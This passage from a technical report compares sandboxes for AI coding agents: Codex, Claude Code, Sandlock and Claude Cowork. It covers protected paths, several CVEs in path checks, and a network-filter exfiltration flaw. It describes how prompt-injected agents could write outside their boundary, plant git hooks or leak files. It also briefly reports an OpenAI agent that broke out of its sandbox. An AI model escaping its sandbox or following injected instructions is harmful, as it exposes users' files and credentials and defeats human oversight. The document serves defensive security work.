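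OpenAI's first working design used a write-restricted token. A token is the record Windows keeps of a process's identity and privileges. When a process with this kind of token tries to write to a file, Windows checks that the user's account has permission and that at least one identity on a separate list attached to the token does too. OpenAI created an artificial identity called `sandbox-write`, put it on the list and gave it permission to write in the workspace. Outside the workspace, Ana's account usually has permission to write but `sandbox-write` doesn't, so Windows blocks the write. The extra check covers only writes, so commands can read whatever Ana can.

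This design does not need an administrator, but its network limits are weak. It sets environment variables that send traffic to a dead address, and a program can ignore them. Windows Firewall would be much stronger, but it can apply rules to a user account and not to a restricted token.

OpenAI therefore built a second version that runs commands under separate Windows accounts. The firewall blocks outbound traffic from one account, and Codex uses another when a command is allowed to go online. This version combines separate user accounts, the oldest form of isolation, with the finer write rules of the first version. An administrator has to approve the setup.

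Windows users can't normally read each other's personal folders, so the setup program has to grant the separate accounts read access to Ana's profile and common system directories. It does this in the background because it can take a long time. If a command still can't read a directory it needs, Ana can add that directory for the session.

OpenAI's *Windows* calls the version with separate accounts `elevated` and recommends it. If company policy blocks the setup, Codex falls back to the earlier `unelevated` version. Both versions can leave folders outside the workspace exposed if Everyone, a built-in Windows group, has write access to them. That group is on the token's list, so writes to these folders can pass the second check. Codex warns about these folders, but the user has to correct the permissions.

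Microsoft later introduced a tool for this purpose, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026). A September change to Codex listed by Navigara adds support for MXC and treats the `elevated` and `unelevated` versions as legacy options.

### Setting a working directory does not confine a process

All these sandboxes need a directory to separate from the rest of the machine. The working directory is the natural choice, but setting it does not by itself confine a process to that directory.

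The kernel records a working directory for every process and uses it to complete relative paths, which don't start from the top of the filesystem. If the test runner's working directory is `/home/ana/shop` and it opens `src/cart.js`, the kernel opens `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.js`.

An absolute path, such as `/home/ana/client-site/index.html`, starts from the root of the filesystem, so the working directory doesn't affect it. Relative paths can lead out of the directory too, because `..` means the parent directory. A process can also change its working directory while it runs. A program that starts in the shop's directory can therefore open any file that Ana's account can open, unless something else prevents it.

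A boundary needs a rule, separate from the working directory, that the operating system enforces. Codex uses writable roots, which are directories where sandboxed commands may create and change files. If a test script changes its working directory to `/home/ana`, outside those roots, its relative paths resolve from that directory, but the kernel still blocks it from writing there.

The working directory and the boundary are easy to confuse because the directory where Ana starts a session is both its first working directory and its main writable root. If she starts Codex in `/home/ana` and chooses `workspace-write`, the boundary includes all her projects and her SSH keys, and commands can change nearly all of them. If a task involves two projects, she can start in one and add the other to `writable_roots`.

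Relative paths can also cause trouble in settings files. Anthropic gives an example of a Claude Code policy that blocks reading the home directory but allows reading the relative path `.`. In a project's settings file, `.` means the project directory, but in Ana's personal settings file it means `/home/ana/.claude`, so the same policy would block her project's files.

### What commands can read and write by default

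The table compares Codex in `workspace-write` mode to Claude Code with its sandbox turned on. It assumes a session started in `/home/ana/shop` on macOS or Linux, with no extra paths in the settings.

| Path | Codex: read | Codex: write | Claude Code: read | Claude Code: write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project file, `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.js` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary file | Yes | Yes, including in `/tmp` | Yes | Only in a per-user temporary directory |
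| Git's records, `/home/ana/shop/.git` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except `hooks` and `config` |
| Another project, `/home/ana/client-site` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SSH key, `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Both products allow reading in every row. The workspace boundary stops a script from deleting Ana's other projects, but not from reading a client's code or copying her SSH key into memory. Both companies probably leave reading open because compilers, package managers and language tools load files from all over a machine, and a narrow limit would break many of them.

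Codex blocks network access by default, which makes this less dangerous, but anything a command prints still goes to the model's remote servers, as with Claude Code. A script could also copy the key into a project file, which Ana might later publish with her code.

Windows is a partial exception. *Commit Graph*, a history of the Codex code, records an early 2026 change that stops the setup program from giving the sandbox accounts read access to the SSH directory. The change was for compatibility with OpenSSH, which warns if other users can read the keys it uses. The `unelevated` version probably lacks this protection because it runs commands under Ana's own account.

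Both products let users restrict reading. Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting blocks reads of the home directory and other places that hold user files, apart from the working directories and some exceptions. Codex's permission profiles, a beta feature due to replace its sandbox modes, combine file and network rules under one name. A profile can deny reading everywhere except the workspace and a minimal set of system files that common tools need. It can also deny access to files by pattern, such as files ending in `.env`, where projects often keep passwords.

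On Linux and Windows, these patterns can miss files. Codex searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox, and the user may have to limit how many levels of directories it searches. A matching file below that depth would stay readable. An exact path avoids the problem.

Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on a computer, however it was configured. OpenAI has kept working on profiles since then, so the warning may be out of date. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.170.0, from November 18, revised the sandbox documentation to explain profiles and fixed cases in which permission updates and child threads lost their sandbox restrictions. Anyone who relies on a deny rule should test it with `codex sandbox`, which runs a single command under the sandbox without involving the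 model.

### Files that trusted programs run later

Files written inside the workspace can still have effects outside it. The project's `.git` directory, where git keeps its version-control records, can also contain hooks. These are scripts that git runs at set moments, such as before it saves a commit. If the script in Ana's package could add a hook, nothing unusual would happen while the sandboxed tests ran. But the next time Ana committed from her own terminal, git would run the hook with her full access.

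The agent's own settings carry the same risk, since they can add hooks and tool servers that run outside the sandbox. Both products therefore use protected paths, which are files and directories inside a writable root that stay read-only because trusted programs load settings or code from them. The two products' published lists of protected paths differ considerably.

| Type of file | Codex | Claude Code |
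|---|---|---|
| Git's records | All of `.git` | `hooks` and `config` inside `.git` |
| The agent's settings and extensions | `.codex` and `.agents` | `.mcp.json` and parts of `.claude`, including settings, skills, commands and hooks |
| Editor settings | Not listed | `.vscode` and `.idea` |
| Shell and git settings in the project | Not listed | Files such as `.bashrc`, `.zshrc` and `.gitconfig` |

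Codex's rule for git is simpler and stricter than Claude Code's. Codex needs approval to write to `.git`, so it also needs approval to make a commit, which gets in the way of normal work. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands save commits and blocks only the parts of `.git` that can make git run other programs. This is more convenient, but Anthropic has to identify every such part, and a sandboxed command can delete the project's saved commits along with its code.

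The difference also affects worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project that share one set of git records. In a worktree, `.git` is a file that points to records stored elsewhere. Codex follows the pointer and protects the directory it leads to. Claude Code also follows it, but makes the shared records writable, again except for `hooks` and `config`, so that commits work.

Claude Code's list extends beyond the project to agent settings in the directories above the working directory and to most of `~/.claude`, which matters if Ana has made her home directory writable. Claude Code also blocks top-level entries such as `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs`, so that a command can't make the project look like a bare repository, which keeps git's records at the top level instead of in `.git`. Otherwise, git might load settings from files that the command had just written.

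This protection can also block legitimate changes. It blocks writes to a top-level file called `config`, even when that file has nothing to do with git. Switching branches can fail if git has to replace a protected file, such as a skill that a team shares through the project. Claude may then offer to run the command outside the sandbox.

Codex lets users override the protection on an individual path, whereas Claude Code users can exempt a protected path only by turning off all of the sandbox's file limits. A custom Codex permission profile that extends the built-in workspace profile keeps `.codex` read-only unless the user overrides it. A profile can also add protections that Codex lacks by default, such as making `.devcontainer`, a directory of settings for development containers, read-only.

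The list of protected paths can also mistakenly differ between operating systems. According to *Commit Graph*, Codex protected `.codex` and `.agents` on macOS and Linux before it did on Windows. An OpenAI developer noticed the omission while writing the documentation and fixed it in early 2026.

Protected paths can't cover everything that someone might run later, because Ana wants the agent to edit much of it. The agent may need to change the shop's tests, its build scripts or the list of commands in `package.json`. If Ana then runs `npm test` in her own terminal, that code runs with her full access. For this reason, OpenAI warns users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. Ana can read the changes before she runs them, though a small change to a long build script is easy to miss. Running the tests in a sandbox or container as well would protect her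 from a change she missed.

Codex also limits what it loads from projects the user has not trusted. Since version 0.169.0, from November 2026, unattended runs in an untrusted directory have kept the project's configuration and tool servers disabled, even when the user allows writes to the workspace. This protects against harmful settings already in the project, while protected paths guard against settings that a command tries to add or change later.

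### Flaws in directory boundaries

A directory boundary also depends on the code that determines where the boundary is and whether a path is inside it. Official advisories from 2025 describe three bugs in such code, all since fixed.

When the model asks Codex to run a command, it can name a working directory, which is useful when a project has several parts with separate tests. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could treat that directory as the writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the result as arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10.

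The kernel correctly enforced the boundary that Codex gave it, but the model had influenced where that boundary was. A mistaken model, or one following injected instructions, could therefore have gained write access to another of Ana's projects. The flaw did not affect the network block, so a command in the default mode still could not have connected to the internet.

OpenAI fixed this in Codex CLI 0.39.0 and version 0.4.12 of its editor extension. The boundary now depends on where the user started the session. Codex also canonicalises the path (converts it to one standard form) and validates it before use. The model can still choose where a command starts, because that choice no longer affects where the command may write.

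**A program compared paths as text.** The other two flaws were in the Model Context Protocol project's filesystem server, a reference program that gives models access to files in a list of allowed directories. It checks paths in its own code, and many users run it with their full permissions. A mistake in the check can therefore expose any file the user can open, unless the user has added another limit.

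One of its checks accepted any path that began with the name of an allowed directory. If `/home/ana/shop` was allowed, the check also accepted `/home/ana/shop-archive`, which is a separate directory. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), which reproduces GitHub's advisory, calls this a colliding path prefix and rates it 7.3 out of 10. A correct check compares whole directory names. It should also resolve any `..` first, because a path can begin in the right directory and then lead out of it.

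Version 2025.7.1 fixed the flaw. Under the older numbering, GitHub's advisory lists 0.6.3 as the fixed version, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 0.6.4.

**A program checked a link's name but opened its target.** A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path, and when a program opens the link, the kernel normally opens the target. A link inside the shop's directory can therefore lead to a file anywhere on the disk. Even a correct comparison of directory names will accept the link if the program compares only the link's own path.

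OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) reports that the same filesystem server could allow access to unintended files through links in allowed directories. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as improper link resolution before file access. Version 2025.7.1 also fixed it.

The general fix is to find a file's real location before checking whether it is inside the boundary. This can still leave a short gap, because another process may replace the file with a link after the check but before the program opens it. A sandbox enforced by the kernel avoids much of this problem. If a command in Ana's Bubblewrap sandbox follows a link from the shop to her SSH directory and tries to write there, the write fails whatever the link is called, because Bubblewrap has mounted that part of the filesystem read-only. Reads succeed because the default rules allow them.

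Links can still cause mistakes when an agent program decides which paths to protect. Some developers keep their settings in a separate repository and make `~/.claude` a link to it. A rule that covered only the link's path would leave the actual settings writable, so on macOS Claude Code also protects the real location. If a link replaces a protected settings file during a session, Claude Code also blocks writes to the link's target, but only from the next command onwards.

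## Sandlock: file and system-call rules for a single process

Claude Code and Codex both let sandboxed commands read most of Ana's files by default. Sandlock, an open-source research sandbox for Linux, by default lets a command read only the paths that its policy lists. It needs no administrator rights, container or namespaces. Cong Wang of Multikernel Technologies and Yusheng Zheng of the University of California, Santa Cruz, described it in their May 2026 paper, *Sandlock*. They built it from three Linux kernel features: Landlock, seccomp filters and seccomp user notification.

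### Landlock: giving up access for good

Landlock lets a process reduce its own access. Any program may use it, because it can only take rights away. The kernel's guide to the feature, Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, sets out the steps:

1. The process lists the kinds of action it wants to limit, such as reading files, writing files or opening TCP connections (the kind that web traffic mostly uses). Once the rules take effect, the kernel refuses any action of these kinds that no rule allows.
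2. The process adds rules. A file rule names a directory and the actions allowed on everything beneath it. A network rule names a port number.
3. The process sets a flag that stops it from gaining privileges by starting a program such as `sudo`.
4. The process applies the rules to itself.

Nothing can undo the last step. The process can add more sets of rules, up to 16, but an action must then satisfy every set as well as the normal permissions of Ana's account. Child processes inherit all these restrictions. Sandlock therefore creates a child process, restricts it, and only then has it load npm, so the script in Ana's package never runs without the limits.

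Landlock's rules don't affect files that were already open, so Sandlock closes nearly all inherited files before it starts the command. Landlock also can't yet stop a process from reading a file's size and date or changing its permissions. Because its network rules specify ports, not hosts, a rule that allows port 443 allows connections to almost every website.

### Why a filter can't check a file name

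Many system calls don't involve files or ports. A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs whenever a process makes a system call. It receives the call's number and arguments, and its result determines whether the kernel runs the call, returns an error or ends the process. Child processes inherit the filter too.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach, but is not a sandbox in itself. For example, if a flaw is in code that only one unusual system call uses, a filter that blocks that call keeps the program from reaching the flaw.

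A filter can test system-call arguments that are plain numbers, such as the type of network connection a program requests. For a file name, the process gives the kernel only the address of the text in its own memory, and the filter can't read what is stored there.

This restriction prevents a race. If a filter could read the path, it might find `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.js` and approve the call. In a program with several threads, which run at the same time and share memory, another thread could then replace the path before the kernel read it, and the kernel would open a file the filter had never checked. Landlock avoids this problem because the kernel applies Landlock's rules to the file it has found.

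### Decisions at run time

Some rules can't be decided in advance or from a system call's numeric values alone. Seccomp user notification lets a filter pass a call to a second process, the supervisor. The kernel pauses the thread that made the call and sends the supervisor its details. The supervisor can read the paused program's memory to find a file name or network address. It then either supplies the result or tells the kernel to continue the original call.

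Letting a system call continue brings the race back, because the kernel reads the arguments again. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". According to the page, a call should be allowed to continue only if something else would block an unsafe version of it.

Sandlock does use it for security decisions, so its safety depends on how it handles the race. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the program's socket. The original call never runs, so changing the address afterwards has no effect. Syd, another Linux sandbox, also carries out calls on a program's behalf, according to its page on Docs.rs.

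A supervisor can't start a program on another process's behalf in this way. When a policy needs to examine a new program's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that might share the memory holding those arguments. If the system doesn't allow this, Sandlock refuses the call. Sandlock doesn't include file names in these run-time checks and relies on Landlock for them.

This is a reasonable answer to the warning, provided the code is correct. Salaün also doubts supervisors of this kind because they may reproduce the kernel's behaviour wrongly. Sandlock has to reproduce little of that behaviour to check a network address, but much more to redirect file changes.

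Wang and Zheng assign each decision to the earliest mechanism that can make it safely. If none can, Sandlock blocks the operation.

| Decision | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Which paths a command may read or write | Landlock |
| TCP ports, if the policy names no hosts | Landlock |
| System calls that are never allowed | Seccomp filter |
| Connections to particular hosts | Supervisor |
| Web requests by method and path | Supervisor and a local proxy |
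| Memory and number of processes | Supervisor |
| Redirected file changes | Supervisor |

An agent program can also give Sandlock a function to call when certain events occur. Installing packages requires the network, for example, but running the shop's tests may not, so the function could remove network access when the test runner starts. Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026) describes the removal of network access as permanent. The function can grant access only within the limits that the policy set at the start. Using the function to ban programs by name would be a mistake, since hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool.

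Sandlock can also restrict the agent program itself after it starts, using Landlock alone. Pirch and colleagues found that all four assistants they tested ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as their input processing. With Landlock in place, a mistake in such a check could not restore access the assistant had given up.

### A policy for Ana's tests

Using the options in Docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.2*, Ana could run her tests like this:

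```
sandlock run --clean-env \
  -r /usr -r /lib -r /lib64 -r /bin -r /etc \
  -w /home/ana/shop -w /tmp -w /dev/null \
  -- npm test
```

Each `-r` makes a path readable, including those that hold the system's programs and libraries, and each `-w` makes a path writable. `--clean-env` withholds Ana's environment variables, including any cloud keys, but she can pass back individual variables that the tests need. The policy has no network rule, so Landlock blocks every TCP connection and the seccomp filter blocks the creation of other kinds of internet socket.

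When the script in the package tries to read Ana's SSH key, the kernel denies access because no rule covers `/home/ana/.ssh`. The same happens with her other projects and her shell's startup file.

The first run may well fail. If Ana installed Node, the program that runs JavaScript, in her home directory, she has to allow access to that directory. Tests that start a local web server need permission to listen on its port and to connect to it. Unlike Claude Code on Linux, Sandlock doesn't give the command a private localhost, so Ana can let her tests use the development database by allowing its local address and port.

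Sandlock's memory limit also needs care because it counts the memory addresses a program reserves rather than the memory it uses, and JavaScript engines often reserve far more than they use.

Two weaknesses are easier to miss. The first is that a rule making the whole project writable also covers `.git/hooks`. Landlock allows an action if any rule in a set allows it, so a narrower rule in the same set can't remove that access. Ana could instead make the project read-only except for the directories where her tests save results. That suits a test run better anyway, but it wouldn't work for an agent that needs to edit the code.

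The second concerns Docker, whose socket has a path on disk. Landlock could not restrict connections to such sockets until version 9 of its interface, and the Docs.rs page mentions control only over abstract sockets, which have no path. If Ana's account can use Docker, she should check whether her sandboxed tests can reach the Docker socket.

### File changes that Ana can discard

Sandlock can protect uncommitted code in a writable workspace with copy-on-write, which keeps the original files unchanged and stores the changes separately.

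When Ana turns it on for `/home/ana/shop`, the supervisor intercepts the system calls that open, delete, rename or create files, and sends changes to a separate directory. When the tests read a file, they get the new version if they have changed it and the original otherwise. Directory listings combine the original directory with the changes.

When the command ends, Sandlock can merge the changes into the project, discard them or keep them for inspection. According to Multikernel, by default it merges them if the command succeeds and discards them if the command exits with an error. This discards the changes from a crashed build but merges those from a malicious script that deletes files and then exits successfully. It may also discard a test report that Ana wanted, because a test suite usually exits with an error when a test fails.

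A dry run is safer for code Ana doesn't trust. It lists every file the command added, modified or deleted, then discards the changes. A new git hook would appear on that list. She still has to read the list, and she would give a long one from a large build no more attention than a long series of approval prompts.

Copy-on-write can't retrieve data that has left the machine. Wang and Zheng suggest holding web requests back until the user accepts the file changes, but they have not built this.

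### Separate limits for each stage

One set of limits may be too loose for a task with several steps. Prompt injection is most dangerous when a single program can read private data, communicate externally and process untrusted content at once. A task may need all three, so blocking one of them for the whole task isn't always possible.

Sandlock lets a developer split a task into a pipeline of stages, each with its own policy. Suppose Ana wants a weekly sales summary sent to an outside reporting service. The first stage can read the shop's orders but has no network access. It passes the totals to a second stage, which can contact the service but can't open the orders file. An attacker who takes over the second stage still can't read the individual orders.

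However, Sandlock doesn't check what passes between the stages. If the attacker controls the first stage, that stage can pass on complete orders instead of totals, and the second stage will send them. Ana could add a check that accepts only a few numbers. She also has to divide the task sensibly, which may be hard for an open-ended coding task because the model chooses the steps as it goes.

### Start-up times and overheads

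Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one workstation running Linux 6.18, with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. For comparison, they ran the same programs without a sandbox and in Docker's common configuration, which has administrator rights. They measured start-up time as the median of 20 runs of `echo`, a program that only prints text. For sustained work, they used Redis, an in-memory database, and took the median of five runs of 100,000 requests each.

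| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start and finish `echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of no sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of no sandbox |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |
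| Round trip for a small network message | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

At these speeds, an agent that ran 300 commands in a session, each in a new sandbox, would spend about 80 seconds starting Docker containers or about two seconds starting Sandlock. But an agent program can instead start one container and run every command inside it, which removes most of the difference.

The Redis figures apply to Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel enforces without the supervisor. The last row shows the effect of having the supervisor handle each message. An extra 0.035 ms doesn't matter for a model call that takes seconds, but it would add a few seconds to a test suite that sends 100,000 small database queries.

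The paper doesn't report how much the default form of copy-on-write slows a build, which is the measurement that would help Ana most. Test suites and builds open thousands of files, and the supervisor handles each of those calls. The paper offers a faster alternative, a filesystem called BranchFS, but gives no timings for that either.

The paper also has no measurements for Bubblewrap. A comparison table lists start-up times of about 30 ms for Bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 ms for the microVM Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but the paper describes no tests that produced these numbers. An earlier project page for *Sandlock* listed about 100 ms for gVisor, so the figures are best read as rough estimates.

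Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's limits with ten simple checks, such as trying to read a file outside the policy, contact a host that wasn't on the list and start too many processes. Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten. These checks would catch a rule that did nothing, but they provide little evidence that Sandlock would stop a determined attacker. Python, make, Node and pytest (a Python testing tool) ran without modification once the policy gave them access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng left a broader compatibility study for later.

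### Kernel versions and kernel flaws

Linux has included Landlock since version 5.13, but Landlock's limits on TCP ports require Linux 6.7, and its limits on signals and abstract sockets require 6.12. By default, Sandlock won't start on kernels older than 6.12. Version 0.8.6 of its Go library, from August 2026, lets developers accept weaker protection on older kernels.

Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever protections the kernel offers. This protects more people, but some of them may think they have limits that their kernel doesn't support. If the sandbox instead refuses to start, the developer knows there is a problem but may then run the command without a sandbox.

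Sandlock's threat model assumes that the program inside may be hostile but the kernel, the supervisor and the agent program around it are sound. It excludes kernel vulnerabilities, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), attackers who already have high privileges, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. The memory and process limits are mainly meant to contain accidents.

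The assumption about the kernel is the most important, because the kernel both enforces the rules and handles the hostile script's permitted system calls. If one of those calls reaches an exploitable flaw, the script could gain control of Ana's whole machine. The seccomp filter makes this less likely by reducing the number of calls the script can make.

Landlock itself can also have flaws. In one case, since fixed by kernel developers, moving a directory out of a mounted area could make the kernel check an incomplete set of rules and give a program access it should not have had. The kernel now checks the rules for both locations. BellSoft's *CVE 2025 68736* rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists 6.12.80 as the corrected kernel package for one of BellSoft's Linux releases. A machine can therefore meet Sandlock's minimum kernel version and still lack the fix.

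### The case for a separate kernel

Wang and Zheng argue that containers and gVisor suit cloud services better than a developer's laptop. Containers need images and extra configuration, and gVisor may not behave exactly as a build tool expects. They built Sandlock and did not test gVisor, so their point about gVisor rests on its general reputation.

The opposing view is that convenience matters less than which kernel hostile code can reach. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, an engineer's blog post on shayon.dev, points out that a process under resource limits still makes system calls to the same kernel, with the same openings for attack. The post also lists three 2025 flaws in runc that let code inside a container write to protected paths on the host. Sandlock avoids those flaws because it doesn't use runc, but the argument about the kernel still applies fully to it.

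Whether a sandbox has its own kernel may not determine how well it stops the attacks Ana is most likely to face. The npm worm that CISA described took credentials from the machine and sent them out. Sandlock's file and network rules would block both steps, while a virtual machine with Ana's home directory shared into it and an open network connection would allow them.

A separate kernel helps when hostile code can also exploit the host's kernel. This was once unlikely for someone running a test suite, but it is more likely now that models can find vulnerabilities themselves, as the OpenAI agent system that broke out of its sandbox did. An attacker also has much more to gain from an escape on a machine that runs code for many mutually distrustful users, and *Sandlock* itself recommends a microVM for that case.

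## Claude Cowork: running the agent's code in a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work, such as organising files, writing documents and gathering research. According to Anthropic's *Overview*, it has the same agent design as Claude Code, but people use it through the Claude desktop app rather than a terminal. Anthropic announced it in January 2026 and made it generally available on macOS and Windows in April, according to Scripps AI Enablement's user guide *Claude Cowork* (2026).

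Cowork still writes and runs code. Suppose Ben, who keeps the accounts for Ana's shop, asks it to combine a year of invoices into one spreadsheet. The model writes a short Python program that opens each invoice, finds the total and saves the result. Ben didn't ask for a program and may not know there is one.

Anthropic first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. It then moved the agent's control program out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Since July 2026 it has been moving sessions to its own servers.

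### Users who can't judge a shell command

An approval prompt for a shell command is useful only to someone who can read the command. Someone who can't might be asked to approve a `find` command that deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders, and they would have no way of knowing whether it also matches a file they need. Anthropic concludes that the boundary should be absolute and always on when the typical user lacks the expertise to judge whether to approve an exception.

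Anthropic contrasts these users with developers, whom it expects to usually be able to evaluate the action proposed in a prompt. In its later experiment, few paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, which weakens that contrast. The argument for a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement seems to apply to many Claude Code users too.

### Inside the machine

Cowork uses the hypervisor that the operating system's maker supplies: Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Hyper-V on Windows. The guest runs Linux. When Ben's Python program starts in it:

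1. The guest's kernel creates the process and handles its system calls. The process belongs to the guest's own process table, so it can't see or stop the programs on Ben's computer.
2. The program opens an invoice. The guest's kernel recognises that the file is in a shared folder and passes the request to the host. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* identifies the connection as VirtIO, a standard way for a guest to use files and devices that the host provides.
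3. The host reads the invoice from the folder that Ben selected and returns its contents.

The guest has its own filesystem, and the host shares only the selected workspace and a `.claude` folder with it. The program therefore can't find Ben's tax records if they are in another folder. Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, let sandboxed commands read most of the user's files by default.

Ben's credentials stay in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. The guest gets a token with reduced rights, valid for one session, and revoking it doesn't affect Ben's own login.

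The guest also filters network traffic, restricts system calls and keeps each session's user separate. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms. Two work outside the guest's kernel and would hold even if a program gained full administrator rights in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic keeps simple because the outer two provide most of the protection.

A separate kernel therefore reduces the danger that Sandlock's threat model leaves out, because hostile code also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the file sharing to reach Ben's computer. However, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that researchers had shown how Cowork could reach files on a Mac outside its sandbox, and that Anthropic had partly mitigated the problem.

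Shared folders also outlast the session. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in a workspace or in an agent's memory files loads again each time the agent starts. A fresh virtual machine doesn't remove the instruction, because the file is on the host.

### The control loop moves out

An agent's control loop sends the conversation to the model, receives the model's tool calls, has them executed and returns the results. In Cowork's first design, which Anthropic calls full-VM mode, the loop ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user.

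In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can exempt a command from the limits. Full-VM mode had a security advantage because no outside process could do this.

But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help Ben find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution in the guest. It also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and broke when the machine's software changed, and some had to run on the host anyway because they worked with a local database or another local program.

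| | Whole agent in the virtual machine | Control loop on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and code | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine |
| Built-in file tools | In the virtual machine | On the host, subject to Cowork's permission checks |
| Local tool servers | In the virtual machine | On the host, if the administrator allows them |
| If the machine can't start | Cowork is unusable | File and web tools work, but commands don't |

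The last row shows a good choice by Anthropic. When the virtual machine is down, a request to run a command returns the message "workspace unavailable", whereas Claude Code would run the command unsandboxed by default.

Anthropic says the change weakens security only minimally, because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code that the agent runs. This claim is true of Ben's Python program, which has the same limits in both designs, but less clearly true of the file tools. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that file access, web fetches and plugins' local tool servers now run directly on the device, where an application-level permission system enforces the user's choice of folders and the organisation's network settings.

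Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them and asks the file tool for Ben's tax records. In the first design, the tool would have found no such file. Now the tool can reach the file, Ben's account has permission to open it, and only Cowork's own check blocks the request. The Model Context Protocol's filesystem server had two flaws in checks of this kind in 2025. Anthropic has concluded that hypervisors and system-call filters have been dependable, while the parts it built around them have failed. By that standard, the change moved some protection from a dependable component to a less proven one.

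Local tool servers lost more protection, because the virtual machine's limits no longer apply to them at all. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. Administrators can turn them off through mobile device management (MDM), the system many companies use to configure employees' computers.

Both designs were in use for a time. According to an earlier Anthropic help page, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, organisations that had joined during the research preview were still on the older design and waiting for Anthropic to migrate them.

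### The same split for Claude Code, Codex and Pi

In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three prototypes that separate the agent from its commands in much the same way. Willison (2026) explains in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that the agent runs on the user's computer as usual and sends each command to a separate sandbox server on the same computer.

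- One prototype runs Linux in v86, an emulator that imitates a PC's processor in software. It needs only Node.js, but emulation is slow, and the emulated processor is a 32-bit model, which some current software doesn't support.
- Another uses Apple Containers, Apple's tool for running Linux containers on a Mac.
- The third uses Quicksand, a Microsoft tool based on the QEMU emulator.

All three accept the same requests, so a user can combine any of them with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi. The user chooses which folders the sandbox can access and whether it can write to them. The sandbox has no network access by default. An optional proxy allows access to named hosts and adds API keys to requests after they leave the sandbox, so neither the agent nor its commands receive the keys.

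Willison considered running the agent inside the sandbox, as the hosting company Fly does with its Sprites product. He decided against it because an agent there can modify itself or its surroundings, and because a boundary between agent and sandbox is easier to audit. Anthropic separated the two for a different reason, to keep Cowork working when the virtual machine failed.

Anthropic saw a benefit in having no process outside the sandbox that could grant exceptions, whereas Willison wants the agent's program and settings kept out of reach of the code it runs. A good design needs both properties, and how nearly it achieves them depends on which tools stay outside the sandbox with the agent loop. Cowork leaves its file tools on the host. Willison's instructions for Pi turn off its built-in tools, so file reads and edits go through the sandbox along with the commands. If hidden instructions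 led the model to ask for Ben's tax records, it would again find no such file there.

Willison is particularly interested in cheaper models and models that run on the user's own computer, which make more mistakes and are more likely to follow injected instructions. He thinks Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review seem to work well, but they are tied to those products and depend on a model's judgement. The sandbox gives the same protection whichever model the agent uses.

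### What each mount mode protects

A virtual machine alone does not protect the files in the shared folder, and many agent accidents damage only those files. Cowork has three modes for sharing a folder, which Anthropic uses to match the risk to the task.

**Read-only** suits Ben's original invoices because a faulty program can't change or delete them. The program can still read them, so this mode doesn't keep them confidential if the program can also send data out.

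Cowork needs **read-write** access to reorganise a folder. A mistaken command can then delete or overwrite anything in it, and Ben's only protection is a backup.

**Read-write without deletion** lets Cowork create and edit files but not remove them. This prevents one of the most common accidents, in which an agent deletes files it mistakes for clutter. It protects less against bad edits, because a program that can write to a file can usually replace its contents. For example, Cowork could still overwrite the correct figures in a spreadsheet with wrong ones.

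How well these modes protect the user's files depends on which folder the user shares. If Ben shares his whole documents folder because the invoices are somewhere in it, he also shares his tax records. Companies can use MDM settings to list the paths that employees may share. Cowork must resolve symbolic links before it checks a path against such a list, for the same reason Codex must.

### Data that left through an allowed domain

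An outside party told Anthropic about a flaw in Cowork's network filter. The filter let code in the guest connect to Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. But that API also stores files for any customer who presents a valid key. The filter checked where a request was going but not which account it was for, so the contents of Ben's workspace could have ended up in another customer's account.

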